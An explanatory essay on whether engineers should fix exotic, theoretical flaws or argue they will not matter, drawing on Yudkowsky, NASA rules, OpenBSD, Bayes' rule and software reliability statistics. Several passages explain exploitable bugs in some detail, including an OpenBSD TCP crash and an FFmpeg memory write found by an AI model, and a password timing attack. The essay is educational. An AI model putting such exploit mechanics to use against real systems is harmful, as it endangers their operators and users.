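# Exotic failure cases in safety engineering: fixing theoretical flaws or arguing that they will not matter in practice

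## What is the dispute about?

In safety engineering, an exotic failure is one that would occur only in circumstances that seem bizarre or extremely rare. Engineers who find that their design allows such a failure can change the design, or they can argue that the circumstances will never arise and keep the design as it is. Engineers, programmers and security researchers disagree about which is better.

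In the stock example, a programmer checking a space probe's operating system before launch finds that it will crash if the seven planets line up perfectly in a row. The programmer could fix the crash, or could argue that the planets will not line up during the probe's working life and spend the time on something else. The example comes from *AI safety mindset* (last revised in August 2017), a page on the explanatory website Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, and other contributors. Yudkowsky favors fixing the crash and attributes the same view to NASA, that the probe's operating system "is just not supposed to crash, period".

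The bug is hypothetical, and leaving it alone is unusually easy to defend because astronomers can calculate where the planets will be far into the future. Engineers can't predict when most of the rare circumstances they worry about will occur.

NASA's published rules are less absolute than Yudkowsky suggests. The current edition of its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and runs to March 2027. It requires software on which safety or the mission depends to start and restart in a known safe state, handle errors, recover from unintended changes to its memory, and prevent any single software event from triggering an identified hazard. A probe that crashed permanently when the planets aligned would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But one that crashed, restarted safely and carried on might comply, since a rule about restarting is only needed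 if software sometimes stops.

NASA (2022) requires managers to track known defects and grade them by severity, but its chapter on defects doesn't require them to fix every one. The agency's handbook page *Software Non-conformance Levels and Fields* lists "No Fix/Deferred" as an ordinary status for a defect. If a defect will still be there at launch, the project should write an Operations Note that explains its effects and how to work around it. The grading is closer to Yudkowsky's view, though, because it measures how much damage a defect could do and leaves out how likely the damage is. A bug that could lose the whole probe therefore ranks as catastrophic however odd its trigger. A loss of function confined to specific conditions is listed two levels lower, which gives managers some leeway. A NASA manager could leave the planets bug in place, but would have to record the reasons.

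### Terms

A *fault* is a defect in a design or component, whether or not it ever causes trouble. An alarm clock whose program mishandles the hour that repeats when summer time ends has a fault all year. A *failure* is an occasion on which a system does something it is not supposed to do, such as the clock ringing an hour late on the day summer time ends. If the clock did not ring at all, but only when a power cut fell within the repeated hour, that would be an *exotic failure*. A *theoretical flaw* is a fault that reasoning or analysis shows to exist but that nobody has seen cause harm in use. An owner who worked out the clock's problem from the manual, without ever having overslept, would have found one.

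A *safety argument* is the chain of premises from which builders conclude that a system is safe. For example, parents who keep medicines on a high shelf rely on the premises that their child cannot reach the shelf and has nothing nearby to climb on. The argument fails when the child learns to push a chair across the kitchen. Taking the chair away is a *patch*, which blocks one known failure but leaves the underlying design unchanged, so the child can still use a stool. A *design fix* makes a whole class of failures impossible or removes the premise they violated. Locking the medicines in a cabinet is a design fix because their safety no longer depends on what the child can climb.

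The programmer whose code crashes when the planets align could likewise patch it by adding a command to switch the computer off that day, or fix the design by rewriting the faulty routine so that no arrangement of planets can crash it.

### From ant farms to OpenBSD

The idea that engineers should care about failures that seem harmless owes much to computer security. In March 2008 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published an essay in *Wired*, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, and reprinted it days later on his own site as *The Security Mindset*. It begins with a toy ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you named.

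Schneier argued in an essay that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then wondered who else could do the same. Schneier thought the important thing was to notice the weakness, and that whether the dealership would gain anything by being stricter was a separate question that required knowledge of the business. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, but added that these are often far more likely than malicious misuse.

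Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, replied to Schneier in a blog post, *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. He used the term "harmless failures" for cases in which an adversary can cause an anomalous outcome that does no direct damage, such as misdirected ants. Felten called such failures bad hygiene and wanted to eliminate them where possible, because a clever adversary can combine several of them into something dangerous.

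Felten's example was in the news at the time. Companies that send automated email, such as an airline announcing a delay, often do not want replies, and many put a made-up return address at donotreply.com on their messages. The domain belonged to Chet Faliszek, a Seattle programmer who had bought it in 2000 as a lark, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008). In *They Told You Not To Reply*, the *Washington Post* article that broke the story, Brian Krebs reported that Faliszek received millions of stray messages a week. Some were replies from customers. Others came from mail servers, which returned a company's message to its supposed sender when the recipient's address was dead, sometimes with the original text attached. The messages included mail meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, and network diagrams and data on security weaknesses from Yardville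 National Bank. Felten also mentions bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Faliszek used to warn the companies, but they kept threatening to sue, so he stopped except in extreme cases, according to Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008).

Felten reasoned that the senders must have known they did not control the domain, and so must have assumed that any replies would be harmless. They could have avoided trouble by thinking hard about what mail might end up there and realising that some of it was dangerous. Or they could have assumed that using the domain would cause trouble and chosen a different address. The second approach protects everyone, not only people clever enough to foresee the bounced messages.

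The case is a little weaker than Felten makes it. One reader answered that the senders had probably assumed that nobody would reply, and Krebs (2020) also wrote that the companies had not considered that someone might own the domain. If so, they overlooked a fault rather than finding one and arguing that it would not matter. The case is better evidence of how easy a design fix can be. Another reader mentioned RFC 2606, a 1999 internet document that reserves certain names, including any ending in ".invalid", so that nobody can register them. A return address ending in ".invalid" would have solved the problem, and nobody would have needed to guess what the stray mail might contain.

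The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, have made Felten's second way their working method. Since the summer of 1996, a small team has been reading the system's code file by file. The project says the team looks for ordinary bugs more than for security holes, and it fixes what it finds without first proving that an attacker could use it. A 2002 slide, *Code Audited for Errors*, states that it is not worth deciding whether a bug is exploitable. The developers report that they have fixed careless mistakes and learned only months later that these had been security holes. In another case, a multi-step attack on the printing software failed because they had already fixed a bug that one of the steps relied on. The project chose these examples from thousands of repairs, many of which may never have mattered.

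Yudkowsky writes that OpenBSD treats any crashing bug, however exotic, as if it were a security flaw. OpenBSD's own list of corrections contradicts this, since it labels the fixes for several crashing bugs as reliability fixes rather than security fixes.

One crash filed under reliability is about as close to the planets example as real software gets. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. A computer receiving data over TCP can report gaps in what has arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of a reported gap but not the beginning, so a report whose start was more than two billion bytes out of place could crash the system. Michael Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, judged that this had probably never happened in practice, but Anthropic noted that an attacker could cause it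 deliberately and remotely. The developers fixed it in three lines of code, and OpenBSD (2026) issued the patch on March 25.

Yudkowsky uses the wrong label but describes the practice roughly correctly. OpenBSD's developers do fix exotic crashes without waiting for one to hurt somebody. But a rule to fix every fault engineers find doesn't address the faults they miss, and this one went undetected through nearly three decades of auditing.

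### The thesis and its opponents

Yudkowsky draws on both Felten and OpenBSD but adds a different reason for fixing exotic failures. Felten worried that an attacker might combine small failures, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a weird special case reveals that the builders are using the wrong algorithm. He argues that builders should fix every exotic failure scenario when failure would be catastrophic and nobody can wait for things to break before fixing them. His reason is that an exotic failure "always means the underlying design is broken", not that it always happens. On this view, the odds of the conditions lining up do not matter, because the programmer has already learned that the code does not stay within its intended limits.

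Yudkowsky applies this strict standard to a hundred-million-dollar probe, to software that operates the control rods of a nuclear reactor and, above all, to advanced AI. He grants that systems built to it still fail sometimes. For a word processor that nobody uses for critical work and that holds no private data, meeting the standard might be a poor use of limited resources, and the makers might reasonably wait for a customer to complain.

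This concession implies that a broken design cannot be the whole reason for fixing a flaw, since a bizarre crash in a word processor is as much a sign of a broken design as the same crash in a probe. The consequences of failure must count as well. Yudkowsky refuses to weigh likelihood, because builders who trust their own judgement of what will go wrong "in practice" are relying on being clever.

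The opposing argument is that effort is limited, and time spent on the planets can't be spent on errors in converting units, which NASA lists among its examples of critical defects. NASA's handbook page *Software Severity Levels* explains that the purpose of grading defects is to let engineers concentrate on the problems with the highest potential impact. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the choice is often between failing because of one thing and failing because of another, so showing that a flaw is real is not enough. Security specialists can share this impatience. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Development practises*, a critique of OpenBSD, criticises "endlessly chasing down imaginary exploits" and calls for defences that eliminate whole classes of bugs.

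Most theoretical flaws never cause harm, and sometimes engineers can know this in advance. A reader of Felten's post gave the example of programs that mark the start and end of an attachment with the same string of 32 random bytes, without checking whether the string also occurs inside the attachment. This is technically a flaw, but a match is so unlikely that it can be ignored. The same reader admitted that this reasoning fails if the "random" bytes come from a clock and a counter that an attacker can guess. But if the bytes really are random, the reasoning seems sound, and an extra check would only add code that could contain mistakes.

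The other half of the objection is that a correction can do harm. Engineers use the term *bad fix* for a correction that fails to remove the fault or introduces a new one. A programmer who changes a tested operating system shortly before launch, to guard against an alignment that will not occur, may well leave the probe worse off. An Operations Note avoids this risk because it changes no code. People who hold this view think that fixing everything is also a risk, and that its advocates take it without considering how likely a bad fix is.

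Evidence could help resolve much of this disagreement. An exotic failure may show that a whole design is wrong, or it may be an isolated flaw in a sound one. Engineers may be good at judging how likely such a failure is, or they may be badly overconfident about anything harder to predict than the positions of the planets. Repairs also have drawbacks, since they can introduce new faults and take attention away from more common dangers. Much also depends on whether the builders could survive the failure, learn from it and try again, which is usually possible with a word processor but not with a lost space probe.

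## Why might a failure that never occurs show that a design is broken?

Yudkowsky's thesis draws on four reasons for fixing an exotic failure. The flaw may be evidence that the engineers are wrong about something their safety argument depends on. It may combine with other faults that also look harmless. Someone may search for the rare input that triggers the failure. And a good fix may free the engineers from relying on a premise they cannot check. Only the first reason implies that the design is broken.

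### What a strange flaw is evidence of

The planets crash disproves the belief that nothing can crash the operating system, but the programmer mainly needs to know how far the mistake extends. There may be a typing error in one line, or the whole system may use numbers without checking them, in which case this crash is just the first one anyone noticed.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, argues for suspecting the worse explanation. Its main speaker, a computer security professional named Coral, argues that a crash shows that some code "does not work like my model of that code", so nobody knows what else it might do. Coral likewise argues that the important discovery about donotreply.com is that a belief about where the bounced mail went was false, regardless of how likely someone was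 to register the domain.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this is good reasoning. Suppose that 5% of designs like the probe's rest on a false premise. When engineers inspect a design with a false premise, they find a strange flaw half the time. When they inspect a sound design, they find one only 1% of the time. Among 1,000 designs, then, 50 have a false premise, and 25 of those turn up a strange flaw. The other 950 are sound, but about 9.5 of them turn one up anyway. So about 34.5 designs have strange flaws, and 25 of these have a false premise:

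P(false premise | flaw) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

One odd discovery has raised the chance of a false premise from 5% to about 72%, and the calculation doesn't depend on how likely the planets are to line up. This is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it means a failure can be informative even if it is very unlikely.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often sound designs have strange flaws. If engineers find them in 10% of sound designs instead of 1%, the probability falls to 21%. It could fall much further for a very large program, because almost any program of that size will crash on some odd input. If engineers would find a strange flaw in every program with a false premise and in 90% of sound ones, finding one raises the probability only from 5% to about 5.5%. A strange crash is therefore much stronger evidence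 against a small program that someone has checked line by line than against a web browser.

### Harmless faults that combine

A flaw can also matter because it becomes harmful in combination with other faults. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the 27-year-old crash vulnerability in OpenBSD depended on two bugs, neither of which could do any damage alone.

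One bug was the missing check on where a reported range of bytes starts. This is usually harmless, since reporting bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10. The other bug was in the code that updates the sender's list of holes, the ranges that have not yet arrived. If a single report removed the only hole and added a new one, the system would write to an invalid address and crash. For that to happen, the report had to start at or before the start of the hole, but after the highest byte reported so far. No number can meet both conditions, so the code looked safe.

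But TCP numbers bytes with 32-bit integers, which return to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting them, which works only if they are less than about 2.1 billion apart, as genuine ones always are. OpenBSD didn't check the start of a range, so an attacker could set it about 2.1 billion bytes away, which made both comparisons true.

If an engineer had noticed the bug in the list code and argued that nothing could reach it, the argument would have been correct for that code alone but not for the whole system. Either checking the start of the range or guarding the write would have prevented the crash.

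Fixing faults one at a time also saves engineers from checking how they combine. Twenty individually harmless faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is more than anyone will check by hand. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one browser attack.

Most combinations of bugs do nothing, and Felten wrote on the Princeton CITP blog that not all harmless failures lead to big trouble. The OpenBSD crash was the most serious result of about a thousand searches of that system, so it isn't a typical pair of bugs. But a second fault could trigger even the planets bug. The operating system responds to stored numbers for the planets' positions, and astronomers can't rule out that a wrong date or a corrupted memory cell would line up those numbers while the real planets were nowhere near each other.

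### Chance and selected inputs

Whether a rare failure stays rare depends on where the inputs come from. Coral describes a system that accepts one kilobyte (8,000 bits) of data at a time, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of these make the system misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10^2300. At a billion random inputs a second, the system would take around 10^2291 seconds to receive a bad one, compared with the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

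An attacker who understands the code doesn't have to wait that long. They can work backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it, rather than guess at random. An input chosen for its effect is a *selected input*.

Mythos Preview found an example in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. Video files can divide each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mark positions that belonged to no slice. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever had that number. But an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, and the last one would match the marker. FFmpeg would then treat a block that did not exist as a neighbour, write outside its allotted memory and crash. The mistake dates from 2003, and a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Researchers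 test FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files, but this testing had missed the vulnerability since it appeared.

*Programming Satan's Computer* describes the same difficulty in protocols that computers use to identify one another. A protocol may involve only two to five messages, yet people routinely found bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham, who wrote the paper, blamed a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will.

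Coral thinks the real danger is selection, which doesn't require malice. It could come from any process that searches for inputs by their effects, perhaps including an AI system. But this argument applies only if something can do the selecting. Nobody can move the planets, so it gives the probe's programmer no reason to expect an alignment. A failure that an attacker can select for may also be minor. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg bug as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

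A reader of Felten's post objected that engineers should fear chance just as much, since over a few billion events it is "more devious than any human adversary". This is true of some flaws but not of Coral's. At a billion inputs a second, a failure that affects one random input in a trillion will happen about every 17 minutes, but one that affects one in 10^2300 will never happen by chance. Engineers need at least a rough estimate of how rare a failure is before they can say only an attacker would find it.

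### Relying on fewer premises

Early shared computers stored passwords as ordinary text in a protected file. In the early 1960s, one administrator at MIT was editing this file while another edited the daily message shown at login. A software error swapped the temporary files they were working in, and for a time every terminal printed the whole password list when a user logged in. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, tell this story to explain why they changed how Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, handled passwords.

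MIT's programmers could have stopped the editor from swapping files, but the password file had other weaknesses. Privileged users could copy it, and anyone who got hold of a backup tape could read it. Morris and Thompson wanted the passwords to "not appear in the system at all". Unix put each password through a function that was easy to compute and very hard to reverse, stored the result and threw the password away. When someone logged in, Unix put the typed password through the same function and compared the results. Programmers now call the stored result a one-way hash.

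In the dialogue, a philanthropist called Amber suggests instead encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. Coral asks why not hide seven keys in seven places. An attacker who has read the encrypted file and one hidden key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, including the other six keys. If there is a 1% chance that somebody finds such a way, the chance of losing the passwords is at least 1%, however many keys there are. That chance would be as low as one in ten million only if the attacker had to find each key separately, with a one-in-ten chance each time. The extra code for hiding the keys might also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

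With hidden keys, the computer can still recover every password, so engineers who argue that the design is safe must assume that nobody can read all the hiding places or trick the computer into decrypting the file. Hashing the passwords removes the need for both assumptions, because the computer no longer holds anything it could turn back into a password. The engineers only have to assume that the hash function is hard to reverse and that users' passwords are hard to guess.

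Of the 3,289 user passwords that Morris and Thompson collected, 86% were easy to guess because they were very short, consisted of five or six letters in the same case, or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names. An attacker with a copy of the hashes could try every word in a dictionary in five minutes and recover about a third of the passwords. So Morris and Thompson made the hash function slower and had Unix combine each password with a random number, called a salt, before hashing it. The salt multiplied the work of testing a guess against a large collection of hashes by 4,096.

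The hash was an improvement because it replaced premises that kept failing with one that held up better. The number of premises matters less, and Coral admits that two true assumptions are better than one false one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current US standard, requires organisations to salt and hash passwords so that guessing takes a lot of computation, even for someone who has stolen the file. It also recommends using a secret key that the organisation keeps separately from the hashes, so Amber's hidden key has survived, but only as an additional layer.

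### A correct proof with a missing premise

The Arbital page has another story about a password, in which the builder has tried extremely hard. A program performs a dangerous action only if someone supplies the right password, and it answers "Yep" or "Nope". The builder proves mathematically that the program cannot act without the password and cannot send any other reply. The computer is in a fortress, in a locked room that takes 12 keys to open, and only a network cable connects it to the outside world.

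A cryptographer then explains how to get the password through the cable. The program compares each guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can try each possible first character many times to average out random network delays, keep the slowest one, and then move on to the second character. A 20-character password made from the 95 printable characters has about 4 × 10^39 possible values, but the attacker only has to test 95 characters in each of 20 positions. That is 1,900 tests, or 1.9 billion guesses even if each test is repeated a million times.

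The builder correctly proved that the wording of the replies revealed nothing about the password. But the safety argument needed the broader premise that nothing an outsider could observe depended on the password, which was false because the timing of the replies depended on it. The design fix is to make every wrong guess take the same time to reject.

Real systems have leaked information through timing. According to Openwall, a computer security project, an early operating system called TENEX leaked passwords this way, one character at a time. Unix leaked user names because it ran its slow password function only if the name existed, so it took about half a second longer to reject a login with a real name than one with an invented name. Morris and Thompson describe the fix, which was to run the function in either case. In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) used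 timing to extract private keys from a web server on their local network.

Modern proofs can have gaps too. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and used an automatic prover to check it. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it was given, but the software still had faults. In one program, an agent had put two items in the wrong order when calculating encryption keys. Nobody had included the correct order among those conditions, so the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a standard program for secure connections.

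The proved parts of a system can be wrong too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries whose makers had used formal proofs. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Cryspen, which makes one of these libraries, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components while large verified ones have stayed free of them. The nine vulnerabilities in unproved code fit that account well, but the four in specifications and proofs are hard to reconcile with it.

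### Rare failures that reveal nothing

Designers can foresee some rare failures and calculate how often they will happen. Another reader of Felten's post gave the example of an attachment whose contents happen to include its 32-byte random separator. Thirty-two random bytes have 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A one-gigabyte attachment has about a billion places where a match could occur, so the chance of a match is about 1 in 10^68. If people had sent a billion such attachments every second since the universe began, the chance of any match would be less than 1 in 10^41.

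Learning that a match is possible tells an engineer nothing about whether the program is well made, because the same is true of every program that uses random separators. If engineers would notice the possibility in half of all designs, sound or not, Bayes' rule gives:

P(false premise | flaw) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.05

The probability is still 5%, and would be at any other rate that was equal for both kinds of design. But an actual match is so unlikely with random bytes that an engineer who saw one should conclude almost at once that the bytes were not random.

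Attackers can sometimes predict the separator. The reader who suggested this example estimated that the odds of a match could then rise to 1 in 100 or higher. OSV's *GHSA-fjxv-7rqg-78g4* (2025) describes a real case in form-data, a JavaScript library that programs use to send form data to one another. The library chose its separators with Math.random(), whose output an attacker can predict after seeing a few earlier values. If the attacker also controlled one field of the form, they could write the next separator into it and add fields of their own. The advisory rates the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Six months earlier, OSV's *CVE-2025-22150* (2025) had reported the same weakness in another library, undici, and rated it medium.

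Morris and Thompson described a similar mistake in 1979. One computer centre gave its users random-looking passwords of eight letters and digits, and trying every combination would have taken 112 years. But the program that generated them had only 2^15 starting values, so it could produce only 32,768 different passwords. A friendly user found every password in use with about a minute of computer time. The 112-year figure was correct for random passwords, just as 10^77 is correct for random separators. Engineers who rely on such a figure need to check where the randomness comes from.

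### What "always" can bear

A design can have an exotic failure without being broken. Password hashing, which Coral recommends, is an example. A hash has a fixed length, and there are more possible passwords than hashes, so some wrong passwords must have the same hash as the right one. The computer will accept them. With a 256-bit hash, a wrong guess has about one chance in 10^77 of working, so no sensible engineer would spend time trying to remove this failure.

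Yudkowsky could answer that nothing has gone wrong here, because the designers knew about these matches and allowed for them. That seems right, but it narrows the thesis, since an exotic failure would then count against a design only when it contradicted what the engineers believed about the system. Even then, "broken" might mean one bad line in a large program.

"Always" is easier to defend as a rule about what to do next. Whenever a failure surprises engineers, they should find out which of their beliefs was false before they argue about how likely the failure is. The probe's programmer should do this even if the planets will certainly not line up. Astronomers can predict the alignment, but the programmer expected no crashes, so the programmer can't rely on the same understanding of the code to identify what else might cause one.

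## How far can an estimate that a failure will not occur be trusted?

An engineer who wants to leave a flaw unfixed has to claim that the failure it could cause is very unlikely. Astronomers can support that claim if the failure requires an alignment of the planets. For most flaws, the estimate has to come from testing, engineers' experience or a theoretical argument, and all of these become less reliable as the probability gets smaller.

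### What failure-free testing shows

The most direct evidence that a program will not fail is a long run without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence such a run justifies for someone who knows nothing else about the program.

Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). An observer with no prior knowledge treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Once the program has run for t0 hours without failing, high rates become less plausible, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Bayes' rule gives each rate a weight of t0·e^(−λt0). The observer then averages the chance of surviving t more hours over all the rates, using these weights:

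P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t + t0)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero to infinity.

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion more is 1,000 / 1,000,001,000, or about one in a million. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

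This observer is unusually pessimistic, since a program that fails 100 times an hour seems as plausible to them as one that almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this is unrealistic, so they also consider observers who start with some confidence in the program. Their target is a 50% chance that the program will last a million hours, and they allow 1,000 hours of testing. In one example, the observer reaches the target only because they gave the program a 45.8% chance before the test, which added about four percentage points.

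Most of the confidence therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the developers' record. If their last n projects all met the target, and the observer knows nothing more, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the sixth project still has a one in seven chance of falling short. Few developers could show even five successes, because finding out whether a program has met such a target takes so long.

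Littlewood and Strigini use the term *ultra-high dependability* for requirements as strict as one failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets such a requirement. Their example system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

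Systems that seldom have to do anything are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so engineers can't speed up its testing this way.

### What a designer has seen

Engineers often dismiss a failure because they have never seen anything like it. In his slides *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, estimates that a typical designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. He compares this with the usual requirement for safety-critical systems, which is less than one failure in 10 million to a billion hours.

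If the designer has seen no failures in 5,000 hours and knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the next 10 million hours will also be failure-free. The fleet will accumulate hours much faster than the designer did. Driscoll points out that all the airliners of a popular type together fly more than 5,000 hours in a few days, and that all the drivers of a popular car together exceed that in a day.

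Even the 5,000 hours teach designers less than the figure suggests, because designers spend almost none of them where the system will operate and see few of the units that fail. Driscoll says that 90% of failures are transient, so nobody sends the unit back, and that repairers deal with most of the rest without involving the manufacturer. Designers can't easily make up for this by reading, because engineers seldom publish papers about single rare faults.

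Driscoll concludes that intuition based on experience can't tell engineers whether a failure is rare enough. This is convincing when a designer rules out a failure only because they have never seen it. But designers also know physics and can analyse a circuit or a program, and Driscoll's numbers don't refute a designer who can explain what would prevent the failure.

### Why extra versions are not enough

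If engineers can't show that one program is reliable enough, they could have separate teams write three versions and have the computer use the majority output. The system would fail only if at least two versions failed on the same input. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours.

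Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show that the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and another version is more likely to fail too. Without assuming independence, the chance that the three-version system fails in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

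Joint failures are as hard to observe in testing as the failures of a single very reliable program. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested this system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

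Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Knight and Leveson still found considerable benefits, on average, from extra software versions. But engineers can't tell from an average how much safer their own system is.

### What later work allows engineers to claim

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate enormous numbers of tests, but engineers then had to trust the testing equipment and the method used to check the answers. They denied ever setting a fixed limit on what anyone could claim, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. If they were rewriting the original paper, they would say more about how confident an assessor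 is in a claim, and they thought engineers should collect evidence about the chance that a program contains no faults.

A method called conservative Bayesian inference puts the assessor's confidence into the calculation. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, applied it to systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, but can't say anything about the other 1%. In the worst case, the system fails on exactly 1 demand in 2,000 if the assessor is right, and on every demand if the assessor is wrong:

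0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

That is about 1 in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. But if the system then handles just 50 demands without failing, it can't be a system that always fails. The highest probability of failure consistent with both the assessor's belief and the test is then 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750.

The same method makes much stricter claims possible. An assessor who was 99% sure that a system failed no more than once in a billion demands would need about 3.7 million failure-free demands to bring the worst case down to two in a billion, and engineers could simulate that many. An observer with no prior knowledge would need about 500 million. But it is hard to justify 99% confidence in such a strict claim before the test. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the engineers notice every failure.

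The worst case in this calculation never falls below the failure rate the assessor first claimed, however long the system runs without failing. It can fall below that rate if the assessor also allows some chance that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find that chance easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, because a system may be simple enough for its designers to have got it completely right.

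Littlewood and Rushby used this idea to solve part of the problem with extra versions. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code and almost certainly contains faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault.

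Engineers can find an upper limit on the chance that both channels fail on a demand by multiplying the chance that the complex channel fails by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. They can't multiply the two channels' failure rates instead, because a difficult demand might defeat both. But the demand doesn't affect whether the simple channel has a fault. If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. However, an assessor doesn't know either figure exactly, and may be wrong about both for the same reason.

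More recent work has made these methods more general, but their results still depend on the starting assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance that a system will handle any given number of future demands, including when it has already failed some tests. They warn that assumptions that are cautious for one claim may not be for another. They also cite earlier work in which even a small correlation between test results made a significant difference.

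### When the argument itself may be wrong

In Bishop and colleagues' calculation, most of the risk came from the chance that the assessor was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already made a similar point about scientific arguments that a catastrophe will not happen. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A scientist who calculates that the risk is one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The actual probability is:

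P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times higher than the scientist calculated. This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, since adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

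To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at journal retraction rates. In a large biomedical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, but one statistical model suggested a rate of 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

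These figures make a one-in-a-thousand chance of error seem reasonable, but they aren't estimates of P(not A), because many errors make no difference to the conclusion. For example, Ord and colleagues write in their paper that NASA lost the "Mars Climate Observer" in 1999 because of a confusion between units. The spacecraft was called the Mars Climate Orbiter, but this mistake doesn't weaken their argument.

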